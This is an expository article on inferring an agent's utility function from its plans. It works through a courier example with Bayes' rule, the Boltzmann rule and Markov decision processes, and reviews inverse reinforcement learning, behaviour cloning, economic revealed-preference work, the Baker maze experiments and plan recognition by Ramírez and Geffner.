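# Inferring another agent's utility function from its plans

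## Plans, preferences and the planner that links them

Inferring another agent's utility function means working out what the agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a machine. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that reflects how much the agent wants it. An observer tries to infer this function from actions such as a purchase, a turn at a junction or a move in a game. The observer can then try to explain what the agent has done, and may be able to predict what it will do in situations where it hasn't been observed.

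People constantly infer what others want from how they act, on very little evidence. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe a woman walking along a street who stops, turns round and runs back the way she came. An onlooker could explain this by supposing that she changed her mind about where to go, that she finished an errand the onlooker missed and set off on the next one, or that she just moves erratically.

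Suppose a courier leaves a depot with one parcel, for either shop A or shop B. Two roads leave the depot, one north and one east, and each leads to both shops. By the north road, shop A is 3 minutes away and shop B is 5. By the east road, shop A is 5 minutes away and shop B is 3. An observer who knows the map sees the courier turn north, sees nothing after that, and has to infer which shop the courier is going to.

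Shop A is the natural guess. To judge how good that guess is, the observer needs an account of what it means to want something and of how an agent's wants affect which way it turns at a junction.

### Preferences and utility

A utility function summarizes an agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison in which a particular agent ranks X above Y. It is usually safer to attach preferences to outcomes than to the objects that help bring them about, because whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room or build a shelter.

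If there are finitely many outcomes, a utility function can represent such a ranking as long as the ranking is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. Transitivity means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. A courier who would rather deliver to shop A than to shop B could have utilities of 1 for A and 0 for B, or equally 7 and 3, since only the order matters. The sizes of the gaps matter once outcomes are uncertain and the agent has to weigh a good result against the chance of a bad one. Ramsey in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944, developed methods for that case. Even then, the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale.

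Some agents have no utility function. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap she likes. If she starts with A, a dealer can trade her C, then B, then A again, leaving her 30 cents poorer with the same stamp. No utility function can represent her preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several cases which suggest that real people sometimes have preferences like this. An observer who tries to infer an agent's utility function is therefore assuming that the agent's preferences don't form such a cycle.

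### The Markov decision process

The courier's errand takes several steps, and an early step affects which later ones are possible. The usual framework for such problems is the Markov decision process, which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call by far the most popular model of an observed agent. It has five parts:

- a set of states, which describe everything relevant about the agent's situation at a moment (for the courier, the position on the map);
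- a set of actions;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), a number for each state and action, which is the form a utility function takes in step-by-step problems;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state under T depend on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

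A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A plan is only a sequence of actions the agent intends to carry out, such as "north, then left at the bridge". If the bridge is closed, the plan doesn't specify what to do next, but a policy does. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, the policy produces exactly one plan from each starting state.

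The value of a policy from a starting state s₀ is the total reward the agent can expect by following it:

V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here E is the average over all randomness, and each action comes from the policy. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps ahead counts for 0.9³ × 10, or 7.29, now. With γ = 0.5, it counts for 1.25. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's from every state.

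Many studies use a simple kind of reward function, a goal, which rewards only reaching certain states and subtracts the cost of getting there. Baker and colleagues use such goals in their experiments, where agents move through small mazes. A step along the grid costs 1, as does standing still, and a diagonal step costs √2. The costs stop when the agent reaches its goal, so the best policy is to take the shortest path. Baker and colleagues use golf to show that the same framework covers more complicated activities. The state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball, every shot costs 1, and the transition function represents the uncertainty about where a difficult shot will land.

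The courier example has the same form if each minute on the road earns a reward of −1 until the parcel arrives. Setting γ = 1 is safe because these rewards stop at delivery. For a courier bound for shop A, turning north is then worth −3 and turning east −5, and the two values are swapped for a courier bound for shop B.

### From wants to behaviour

Those four numbers do not yet say what the courier will do. An agent can fail to find the best route, or can have the wrong map. The planner is the process that turns a utility function and beliefs into a policy, including the agent's errors and limits:

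policy = planner(utility function, beliefs)

The agent's beliefs are about what state it is in and what its actions will lead to, and they may differ from the true T. A perfect planner returns the policy that would be optimal if those beliefs were right. Other planners do worse. For example, a greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores later rewards. It couldn't help the courier choose between the two roads, because the reward for the first minute is the same on both.

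The observer knows only the agent's policy, and usually only part of it. A single observed action shows the policy's output in one state on one occasion. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) set this practical difficulty aside by giving the observer the entire policy and complete knowledge of the environment. They define a planner as a function p from reward functions to policies, and they count a pair (p, R) as compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π. The observer then has one equation with two unknowns, p and R, and they prove that no amount of further observation would separate the two without extra assumptions. Their planner has no separate input for beliefs, so a false belief has to be treated as part of the planner. It seems better to keep beliefs separate, because they respond to new information and a planning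 habit may not.

The courier's turn north has several possible explanations. The most obvious is that the courier wants to reach shop A, knows the roads and plans well. But the parcel could be for shop B, and the courier could dislike the traffic on the east road enough to spend two extra minutes avoiding it, a preference that a list of two possible goals would miss. The courier could also be heading for shop B and mistakenly believe that roadworks have closed the east road. Or the courier could be heading for shop B, dislike neither road and have an accurate map, but turn north out of habit without comparing the routes.

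These four couriers all turn north at the gate, but they will respond differently when conditions change. A notice that the east road is open will send the misinformed courier east the next day, while the other three keep turning north. The courier who was avoiding traffic on the east road will switch after learning that it has cleared. The courier with the habit may keep turning north for years. An observer who has noted only "turned north, so wants shop A" will mispredict three of the four, so predicting what the couriers do next requires attention to the right side of the equation as well as the turn itself.

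### Bayes' rule

Since several explanations fit, the sensible output is a probability for each of them. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. For goals, in the form that Baker and colleagues use, it reads:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer computes the right side for every candidate goal and scales the results to add up to 1. The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer sees any actions. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with this goal would take the observed actions. The left side is the posterior, the probability of the goal given those actions.

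Suppose a courier bound for shop A turns north 80% of the time, a courier bound for shop B turns north 20% of the time, and the depot sends couriers to the two shops equally often. Multiplying the probability of a north turn by the prior probability of each destination gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for shop A and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for shop B. After a turn north, the posterior probability of shop A is therefore 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. If the depot sends only one courier in five to shop A, the products become 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.8, which are equal, so the same turn leaves the two shops equally likely.

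The prior can come from the depot's records. The likelihood is harder to specify, because it depends on assumptions about how the courier plans and what the courier believes. If the courier plans perfectly and knows the roads, the likelihoods are 1 and 0, and a single turn is enough to identify the courier's preference. If the courier tosses a coin at the gate, both likelihoods are 0.5 and the turn carries no information. Most work assumes something in between, very often the Boltzmann rule, under which mistakes that lose more utility are rarer.

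Uncertainty about beliefs enters the calculation in the same way. In the example of the depot that serves the shops equally often, suppose that half of all couriers have heard a false report that the east road is closed, and that those who have heard it always turn north. The likelihood of a turn north is then the average over the two groups, which is (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9 for shop A and (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6 for shop B. The same turn north now gives shop A a posterior of 60% instead of 80%, because the observer has changed their assumption about what couriers believe.

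In principle, the observer could compute a joint posterior over utility functions, beliefs and planners, but this also requires a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the likelihood of a policy given a reward function is a sum over all possible planners, each weighted by its prior probability, so the likelihood is undefined without those weights.

### Where the question arose

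Four fields came to this problem more or less separately, and they differ mainly in what they were willing to take as given.

In economics, inferring utility was first a problem of measurement. By the early twentieth century Pareto had argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately enough to build a science on it, and that economists should rely on rankings instead. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and tried to eliminate utility by working from observed choices alone, but the research programme he began ended up producing tools for inferring it. He required that a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another is affordable never buy the second when the first is affordable. As *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts, Houthakker showed in 1950 that a stronger version of this condition has the same implications for demand as a utility function does, and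 Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite set of purchases.

Philosophers objected that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows the chooser's beliefs. Beck repeats the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will probably mispredict what Sam eats next. Models of consumer choice mostly avoid this problem by assuming that consumers have all the relevant information, and therefore true beliefs. Berneman, in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that choices would fail to reveal preferences even then. One possible reason, given the equation above, is that the planner is still unknown.

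Computer scientists called this problem plan recognition. Baker and colleagues describe early systems, from the 1970s and 1980s, as storing hierarchies of tasks and subtasks and checking which goals the observed actions were logically sufficient or necessary for. Later systems gave probabilities, but their designers had to specify the likelihood of each action under each goal in advance or estimate it from a large record of past behaviour. A model of planning can instead calculate this likelihood, even for a map that nobody has travelled before.

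Psychologists have studied how people make this inference. Heider and Simmel found in 1944 that adults readily see purposes in simple shapes moving on a screen. In the 1990s Gergely, Csibra and their colleagues showed moving shapes to infants between six and twelve months old, and reported that the infants expected a shape to keep taking the most efficient route to its goal when the obstacles changed. Given any two of the environment, the action and the goal, the infants could work out the third. This scheme leaves out the agent's beliefs. Baker and colleagues, who formalized it, treat it as the special case in which the agent sees its whole surroundings, so its beliefs match them.

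Machine learning researchers were the last to take up this problem. Russell (1998) introduced inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, partly to model human and animal behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from rewards and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning, as Arora and Doshi define it, looks for the reward function that best explains an agent's behaviour, given a Markov decision process without its reward function and either the agent's policy or recorded sequences of its states and actions. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, which fixes the planner and leaves only the reward function unknown. Even so, they found that many reward functions fit any given policy, including one that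 is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

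## Deciding whether to model preferences or only behaviour

Since so many reward functions fit the same behaviour, an observer might prefer not to model preferences. The observer would record what the agent does in each situation and assume it will do the same next time. Machine learning researchers call this behaviour cloning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that it learns a policy directly from demonstrations, without the reward function that inverse reinforcement learning infers.

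Behaviour cloning predicts what the courier will do by counting what the courier has done before. If the courier has turned north on each of the last hundred mornings, it predicts another turn north tomorrow. That prediction will usually be right whatever the courier's reasons are, and the observer avoids the risk of guessing those reasons wrongly because the method doesn't require a guess.

### When circumstances change

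Suppose a behavioural model consists of a tally of the turns a courier makes each morning, and the courier has always turned north. If a barrier then closes the north road, the tally includes no mornings like this, so the model can only predict a turn that the courier can no longer make.

Suppose every parcel has gone to the same shop, but the observer never saw which. The courier may want to reach shop A, or may be delivering to shop B and like the north road enough to spend two extra minutes on it. Both explanations fit a hundred turns north equally well. If the north road is closed, the courier turns east under either explanation, but drives five minutes to shop A under the first and three minutes to shop B under the second. Someone waiting for the parcel at shop A would want to know which explanation is true.

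An observer who has a reward function can account for the barrier by updating the transition function to match the new map and rerunning the planner. This is why Arora and Doshi argue that a reward function carries over to new settings better than a policy. Even a change in how reliably actions work can make a learned policy unusable, whereas a reward function may only need values for any new states. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which a policy copied into a changed environment produces meaningless behaviour, even when the agent starts from the same place.

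The reward function has to be the right one, though. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of behaviour, a reward function learned under one transition function may lead to the wrong policy under another. An observer who concluded that the parcels were going to shop A when they were going to shop B would make this kind of mistake.

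Economists call the argument for modelling preferences the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 paper. The standard example is the Phillips curve, a past pattern in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. A government that raised inflation to create jobs could break the pattern, because people would come to expect the inflation and act differently. According to *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), Lucas concluded that reliable policy analysis needs models built on "deep parameters", meaning people's tastes and the technology and resources available to them.

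Economists tested this idea on a form of transport that did not yet exist, a new railway in San Francisco called the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART). Daniel McFadden, who led the test, describes it in Access Magazine. The official forecast in 1973 was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. It was loosely based on a model that predicts traffic between two zones from their size and the travel time between them. McFadden's team instead used individual travellers' choices to estimate how much they minded costs, waiting and other aspects of a trip, then described the new trains in the same terms. They forecast 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%.

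McFadden admits that his BART forecasts were partly "right for the wrong reasons", since they overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport. Train's *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (1977) reports much larger errors in a model of the same type. Train fitted it to the choices of 771 commuters before BART opened, using the Boltzmann rule, which economists call multinomial logit. The model predicted that 7.53% of commuters would walk to a station and take BART, but only 0.63% did. Across all ways of reaching a station, it predicted a BART share of about 12.3%, compared with an actual share of 6.8%. Train's later data suggested that walking to BART had some unmeasured drawback that walking to a bus did not. If so, no choice made before BART opened could have revealed how much people minded that drawback. An inferred preference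 carries over only to situations whose features the agent has already had to weigh.

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* by using both to predict the sure sum of money that a person would consider as good as a given lottery. Two of their models, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, assume that people have preferences over risky outcomes. The other two, a random forest and a kernel regression, are flexible algorithms that fit patterns in the data without that assumption. When the training and test data came from the same group of people, the flexible algorithms predicted slightly better for most groups.

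The order reversed when Andrews and colleagues fitted the models to some groups and tested them on another. They expressed each error as a multiple of roughly the lowest error achievable on the new group. In the worst 5% of cases, this multiple exceeded 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory and 6.42 for the random forest. The gap almost disappeared when they compared only groups that had faced the same lotteries. So the flexible algorithms predicted well for new people but badly for new lotteries, which are the equivalent of the barrier on the north road. This is good evidence for modelling preferences, but it comes from a single prediction task. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) warns that a model that predicts well for one kind of lottery may do worse with another.

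### Offers, threats and help

Suppose the north road is open again, and a dispatcher offers the courier a bonus for taking the east road. The tally contains no bonuses, so it doesn't help predict whether the courier will accept. A courier bound for shop A loses two minutes by going east, and should accept any bonus worth more than two minutes of driving. A courier bound for shop B who likes the north road already gives up two minutes to use it. The bonus this courier would need depends on how much more than two minutes the road is worth to them, which can't be inferred even from a hundred turns north. The same calculation applies to a threat, such as a fine for going north.

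Todd and Wolpin (2006) predicted how families would respond to the subsidy that Mexico's PROGRESA programme paid to those who kept their children in school. They fitted a model of parents' decisions using only families who had not received the subsidy. They could do this because a child who goes to school gives up wages, and children's wages differed from place to place. Families' responses to those differences show how they trade schooling against money, and a subsidy changes the same trade-off. The predicted effects were similar to those found in a randomized experiment.

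Helping an agent requires knowing which outcomes would be better for it, and a prediction of its next action doesn't provide that. *Modelling Agents Endowed with Social Practices* (2018) gives the example of someone who values the environment above efficiency but habitually drives to work. An assistant that learned only from this person's behaviour would have the car ready every morning, while one that knew what the person valued might suggest a train. To infer those values, the assistant would have to make an assumption about the planner, namely that the person drives out of habit and not because they prefer cars.

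### The case for modelling only behaviour

If the description of a state includes barriers, bonuses and fines, a complete policy already contains every prediction made above. An observer who had this policy could predict the courier perfectly without knowing what the courier wants. The observer would also not need to divide the courier's behaviour into a planner and a utility function, a division that behaviour alone doesn't determine.

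In principle, a complete policy seems to be enough for prediction, but in practice the observer never has one. Ten roads that can each be open or closed give 1,024 combinations, and a courier who works 250 days a year would need more than four years to see them all, even if none repeated. With a map and a planner, a utility function specified by a few numbers can predict the courier's route for every combination. Even a complete policy would not be enough for someone who wanted to help, because it doesn't distinguish the courier's mistakes from their preferences.

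Data about other agents can fill some of the gaps. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) describes a neural network trained on many agents in many small mazes. Given at most five past runs by an unfamiliar agent, the network predicted what that agent would do in a new maze. The predictions were broadly accurate, although the design did not require the network to infer a reward function. The network may have learned something that serves the same purpose. An observer with records of only one courier would have no such training data.

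Habit is a stronger reason to leave preferences out. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) adopt an account in which an agent acting from habit repeats what has brought rewards before, without working out the consequences again. This takes little computation, but the agent doesn't adjust to a change until it has experienced the results. They describe an experiment by Adams in which rats learned to press a lever for food. Adams then made the food unappealing by pairing it with illness, away from the lever. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, but rats with extensive training carried on. An observer who knew the rats no longer wanted the food would have wrongly expected the second group to stop too.

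People who watch others also underestimate habit. Gershman and colleagues showed 264 adults a map on which a commuter took the shortest route home either twice or eight times, and then opened a shortcut. After two repetitions, 94% of participants predicted that the commuter would take the shortcut, and after eight, 86% did. But virtual-maze studies suggest that after nine repetitions, most people miss half of the shortcuts that open up.

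Asking the agent what it intends may not solve the problem. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) reviews evidence that people with stronger habits are more certain of their intentions, even though intentions predict strongly habitual behaviour less well.

Inferring goals also takes time. In *Making Smart Social Judgments Takes Time*, Krogh-Jespersen and Woodward (2014) showed 40 fifteen-month-olds a video of an actor either grasping something or brushing it with the back of her hand, and then changed the scene. Infants who had seen the grasp looked ahead to where the actor would now move to achieve her goal, but they made these predictions more slowly than predictions based on location.

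### Behaviour as short programs

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) represents an agent's routine as a short computer program. Its method, ROTE, gives a large language model a record of what an agent observed and did, and the model writes about 30 Python programs that might have produced those actions. One program might be "go left until you reach a wall, then go right until you reach a wall". ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to weight the programs instead of goals.

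The prior is the probability that the language model gave to the program's text. The likelihood assigns a probability of 1 − ε to the action that the program selects at each step and divides ε equally among the other actions. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, a program's likelihood is multiplied by 0.9 for each match and 0.02 for each mismatch, so a few mismatches nearly rule it out. To make a prediction, ROTE runs the remaining programs on the current situation and takes a weighted vote.

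Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world with six actions and in a household simulator with 19 tools. ROTE beat behaviour cloning, a language model that predicted actions directly, and AutoToM, in which a language model proposes goals and beliefs and inverse planning chooses among them. For ROTE, direct prediction and AutoToM, the table gives the best accuracy reached with any of three language models.

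| What the method predicted | ROTE | Language model alone | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents' next ten actions | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People's next ten actions | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Next tool used in the household simulator | 54% | 33% | 5% |

Random guessing would score about 17% in the grid world and 5% in the simulator. AutoToM's best scores on the last two tests are no better than chance, and it scored zero on every test with two of the three language models. This suggests that AutoToM was not working properly in these settings, so its defeat is weak evidence against inverse planning in general.

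The grid-world tests also suited ROTE. Jha and colleagues wrote ten short programs for the scripted agents to follow, and the human players acted out the same ten. ROTE predicted the players' next actions about as well as other people did, doing better on repetitive patterns and worse on goal-directed tasks such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The household simulator is a fairer test, because its agents pursued goals and saw only part of their surroundings, but ROTE had to predict only which tool an agent would use, not what it would use the tool on.

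To test generalisation, Jha and colleagues had ROTE observe a scripted agent for 20 steps and then predict the agent's next ten actions on a different map, using the same programs with the same weights. Accuracy fell, but ROTE still beat every baseline. A routine like "patrol counterclockwise" works on any map with walls, so moving to a new map is a milder change than adding a barrier that makes the routine impossible.

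For a single prediction, ROTE is slower than behaviour cloning or asking a language model directly, because it has to write the programs first. Running them afterwards takes very little computation, so over many steps ROTE becomes orders of magnitude faster than the other methods based on language models. When Jha and colleagues forced the programs into a rigid format of states and transitions, accuracy held up for scripted agents but fell sharply in the household simulator. They suggest that inverse planning may suit such settings better.

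### Choosing an approach

An observer can first check whether the record of the agent's behaviour includes situations like the one being predicted, with the same options, information and stakes. If it does, a tally of past choices or a short program will probably predict well, and inferring preferences is unlikely to be worth the trouble.

When a new situation prevents an agent from doing what it usually does, its preferences are the better guide to its behaviour. A barrier, for example, forces even a habitual courier to reconsider the route. A new shortcut leaves the old route open, and a courier who has driven that route for years may ignore it. Habit is more likely after many repetitions, and when the agent decides quickly or is distracted. The observer can weigh both possibilities. If a planning courier always takes the shortcut and a habitual one never does, an observer who thinks there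 is a 60% chance that the courier is acting from habit should put the chance of the shortcut at 40%.

The purpose of the prediction can require a model of preferences even when other considerations favour modelling only behaviour. To judge how an agent will respond to an offer or threat unlike any it has faced, the observer needs to know how much the agent cares about what is at stake. A helper needs to know the agent's preferences even when a tally of its past actions predicts its behaviour perfectly. For example, a courier who takes parcels for shop B up the north road out of habit is completely predictable, but a helper who knows that the courier prefers shorter trips could mention that the east road would save two minutes a day.

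## Inferring a goal with an assumed planner

The simplest way to infer an agent's goal is to assume how the agent plans, then work out which goals would have led it to act as it did. The assumption allows the observed actions to provide evidence about the goal. Baker and colleagues call this method inverse planning.

The observer begins with a list of possible goals and a prior for each. For each goal, the observer calculates the utility the agent would get from each available action if it acted optimally afterwards, and converts those utilities into probabilities. The observer then multiplies the probabilities of the actions the agent took to get the likelihood used in Bayes' rule.

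### From costs to probabilities

Suppose the courier's depot has moved, and the journey times in minutes are now as follows.

| First turn | To shop A | To shop B |
|---|---|---|
| North | 6 | 7 |
| East | 8 | 6 |

Couriers sometimes take the slower road, and presumably do so more often when it costs them one minute than when it costs them two. The Boltzmann rule expresses this idea:

P(action | goal) = exp(−β × cost of the action) / sum of exp(−β × cost) over all available actions

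Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and β (beta) measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. An agent who follows this rule is called Boltzmann-rational. When a problem has rewards instead of costs, the value of each action replaces the negative cost.

With two roads, the rule depends only on the difference in travel time. If one road saves d minutes, the odds of taking it are exp(βd) to 1. Going north saves two minutes for a courier bound for shop A, so with a β of 1 the odds are about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 0.88. For a courier bound for shop B, going north takes a minute longer, and its probability is 0.27. If the depot serves the two shops equally often, the posterior probability of shop A after a turn north is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 0.77.

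The answer changes a lot with beta.

| Beta | P(north), bound for A | P(north), bound for B | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 4 | more than 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The map, the prior and the turn are the same in every row, so the strength of the evidence varies only with the courier's assumed reliability, beta. The turn favours shop A by 3.3 to 1 if beta is 1, but only by 1.4 to 1 if beta is 0.25. An observer who sets beta too high will be overconfident after a few actions, and one who sets it too low will learn too slowly.

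Past journeys with known destinations can help set beta. If 88 of 100 couriers bound for shop A turned north, the odds of turning north were 88 to 12. The natural logarithm of those odds is about 2, and dividing it by the two minutes saved gives a beta of 1. This value applies when time is measured in minutes, and an observer using seconds would have to divide it by 60. An observer with no such records could put a prior on several values of beta and average over them. If beta is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1, the posterior for shop A is 0.68.

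Even with the right beta, the Boltzmann rule assumes a particular pattern of mistakes. Each cost in the example is calculated as if the courier takes the best route after the first turn, so the rule describes a courier who may make a mistake at this junction but compares the roads as if no mistakes would follow. The rule also makes high-cost mistakes rare, but an agent that can't plan far ahead may reliably make one, so modeling that agent requires a different planner.

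### Several actions, and a change of mind

The courier reaches a fork two minutes up the north road. Shop A is 4 minutes away by the left branch and 5 by the right, and shop B is 7 minutes away by the left branch and 5 by the right. With a beta of 1, a courier bound for shop A turns left with probability 0.73, and one bound for shop B does so with probability 0.12.

Before the courier turns, the observer can predict the direction by averaging over the two destinations. The probability of a left turn is 0.77 × 0.73 + 0.23 × 0.12, or 0.59. If the courier does turn left, the likelihoods become 0.88 × 0.73 for shop A and 0.27 × 0.12 for shop B, and the posterior for shop A rises to 0.95.

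Multiplying in this way assumes that, for a given goal, a mistake at one junction doesn't make a mistake at the next more likely. A courier with an outdated map would break this assumption, because one false belief can cause several wrong turns. The observer would treat those turns as independent evidence and become too confident. The calculation also divides all the probability among the goals on the list, so if the parcel is for a third shop, the observer may become confident in the wrong shop.

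If the courier turns right at the fork, the observer is back at even odds between shop A and shop B. A courier bound for A would have wasted a minute at the fork, and one bound for B would have wasted a minute at the gate. The two actions together have a likelihood of 0.24 under either goal.

Perhaps neither turn was a mistake, and the dispatcher called to change the destination from A to B. Suppose the dispatcher redirects one courier in ten, equally often in each direction, and always between the gate and the fork. The prior probability of a change from A to B is then 5%. A courier redirected this way would have taken the better road both times, which has a probability of 0.88 × 0.88, or 0.78. After the right turn, the posterior probability of this change is 15%, and the probability that the courier is now heading for shop B is 57%.

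### The maze experiments

Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals this way, and which kinds of goal they consider. They showed participants animations of a dot moving through a simple maze and told them the dot was an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, the maze had three marked goals and a wall rising from the bottom edge. The animation paused partway, and 16 participants rated how likely each goal was.

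Four models competed to predict the ratings. They all used the Boltzmann rule, but differed in the goals they allowed:

- Under the fixed-goal model, the alien heads for one place until it gets there.
- Under the changing-goal model, the alien has a set probability of switching to another goal after each step.
- Under the nested-goal model, the alien may have a subgoal, a place it wants to visit on the way to its final goal.
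- The heuristic model looks only at the latest step and assumes that the alien is probably heading for whatever it just moved towards.

In the second experiment, another 16 participants saw the alien's whole path and then rated which goal it had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants watched up to four complete journeys by the same alien and then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

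| Model | Goal during the journey | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Nested goals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic scored 0.96 in the first experiment, almost as high as inverse planning, but the two models made similar predictions for most of the paths. If an alien walks straight towards a goal, its latest step is as informative as the whole path. The models disagreed when the alien went round the wall even though the wall had a gap that offered a shorter way to goal B. By the tenth step, the alien's recent movements fitted goals A and B equally well, but participants rated A nearly twice as likely. They seem to have reasoned that an alien heading for B would have used the gap. The heuristic rated the two goals about equally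 because it ignored the earlier part of the path.

The hindsight task was hard for the fixed-goal and nested-goal models because they assign one final goal to the entire path, so their answer is the same at every point. People's answers varied along the path. For example, they could conclude that an alien had first headed for A and later switched to B.

Predicting a new journey required a model with subgoals. If an alien passes through the same spot from several starting points, it probably wants to visit that spot and will probably do so again. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model treated each detour as an arbitrary change of mind, so it predicted more such changes in future.

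A model with subgoals could explain any path perfectly by placing a subgoal at every bend. Bayesian inference limits this because more complicated goals have lower priors. A long detour is harder to attribute to chance than a small one because it would require many unlikely steps. Participants were accordingly more willing to infer a subgoal when the detour was longer or when they had seen it more than once.

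The best-fitting values of beta also show that beta measures more than the agent's reliability. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted people's judgements best with a beta of 0.5 and the changing-goal model with a beta of 2, even though the paths were identical. The fixed-goal model could not represent a change of mind, so it treated the resulting turns as mistakes. If an agent appears very unreliable, an observer should therefore check whether the list of candidate goals is too narrow.

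An observer can infer the type of goal instead of choosing it in advance. Baker and colleagues calculated the probability of all the paths shown in an experiment under each model. In all three experiments, the model that gave the paths the highest probability also best matched people's judgements. An observer could give each type of goal a prior and use the same calculation to update it on the agent's behaviour.

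These correlations measure how closely inverse planning matches people's judgments. The experimenters designed the paths and the alien had no real goal, so the correlations can't show how accurately either people or the model infer goals. The results are good evidence that people, or at least the MIT volunteers who took part, judge simple movements roughly as inverse planning would, but they don't establish whether the same assumptions give correct answers about real agents.

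### Comparing the costs of whole plans

For a small maze, a computer can store the cost of every action in every square for every goal. This becomes impractical when a state describes many objects, such as the positions of all the packages, trucks and planes in a delivery network. The calculation above also needs an unbroken record of the agent's actions from the start, which an observer may not have.

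Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, avoided both requirements by working with whole plans. They kept a goal as a candidate if at least one optimal (lowest-cost) plan for it included all the observed actions in the right order. Ordinary planning software can check this by treating the observed actions as extra goals to achieve along the way.

In one example, an agent wants to rearrange a pile of six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". Each word takes at least 14 moves. The observer sees only three of the agent's moves, with unknown gaps between them. The agent could make those moves and still spell "tray" in 14, but the other two words would take longer, so "tray" is the only goal left.

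This test assumes a perfect planner, and a single wasted move can eliminate the true goal. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced it with a probability. For each goal, the planning software finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that doesn't. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the likelihood of the observations is:

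P(observations | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

For the courier seen turning north, Δ is 6 − 8 = −2 for shop A and 7 − 6 = 1 for shop B. With a beta of 1, the likelihoods are 0.88 and 0.27, as before. The two methods agree here because the only observation is a choice between two roads.

A comparison with plans that leave out the observed actions can separate goals that a comparison with the best plan cannot. Suppose an agent on a grid can move only horizontally or vertically, and its first move is up. One possible goal is directly above it, and two others are above it to the left and right. Moving up first is part of an optimal plan for all three. But an agent headed for the left or right goal could have moved sideways toward it first without lengthening its path. Moving sideways first would lengthen the path to the goal directly above, so the move up is better evidence for that goal.

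In another example, an agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six goals by a path that isn't optimal for any of them. The earlier test would reject all six. The probabilistic version ranks them, and the ranking changes as the agent moves. After six steps, the observed path has added 3.2 to the cost of reaching goal A, compared with the lowest-cost alternative, but only 0.8 to the cost of reaching goal C, so C is more likely than A. After 11 steps, the method correctly ranks goal E first.

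Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six simulated domains. In the hardest, the observer had to choose among 20 words that an agent might be spelling with blocks. When the observer used planning software that always finds an optimal plan, the true word was always among those ranked most likely. But when the observer saw only a tenth of the agent's actions, an average of six words tied for first place. The average fell to 2.2 with half the actions and to 1.1 with all of them.

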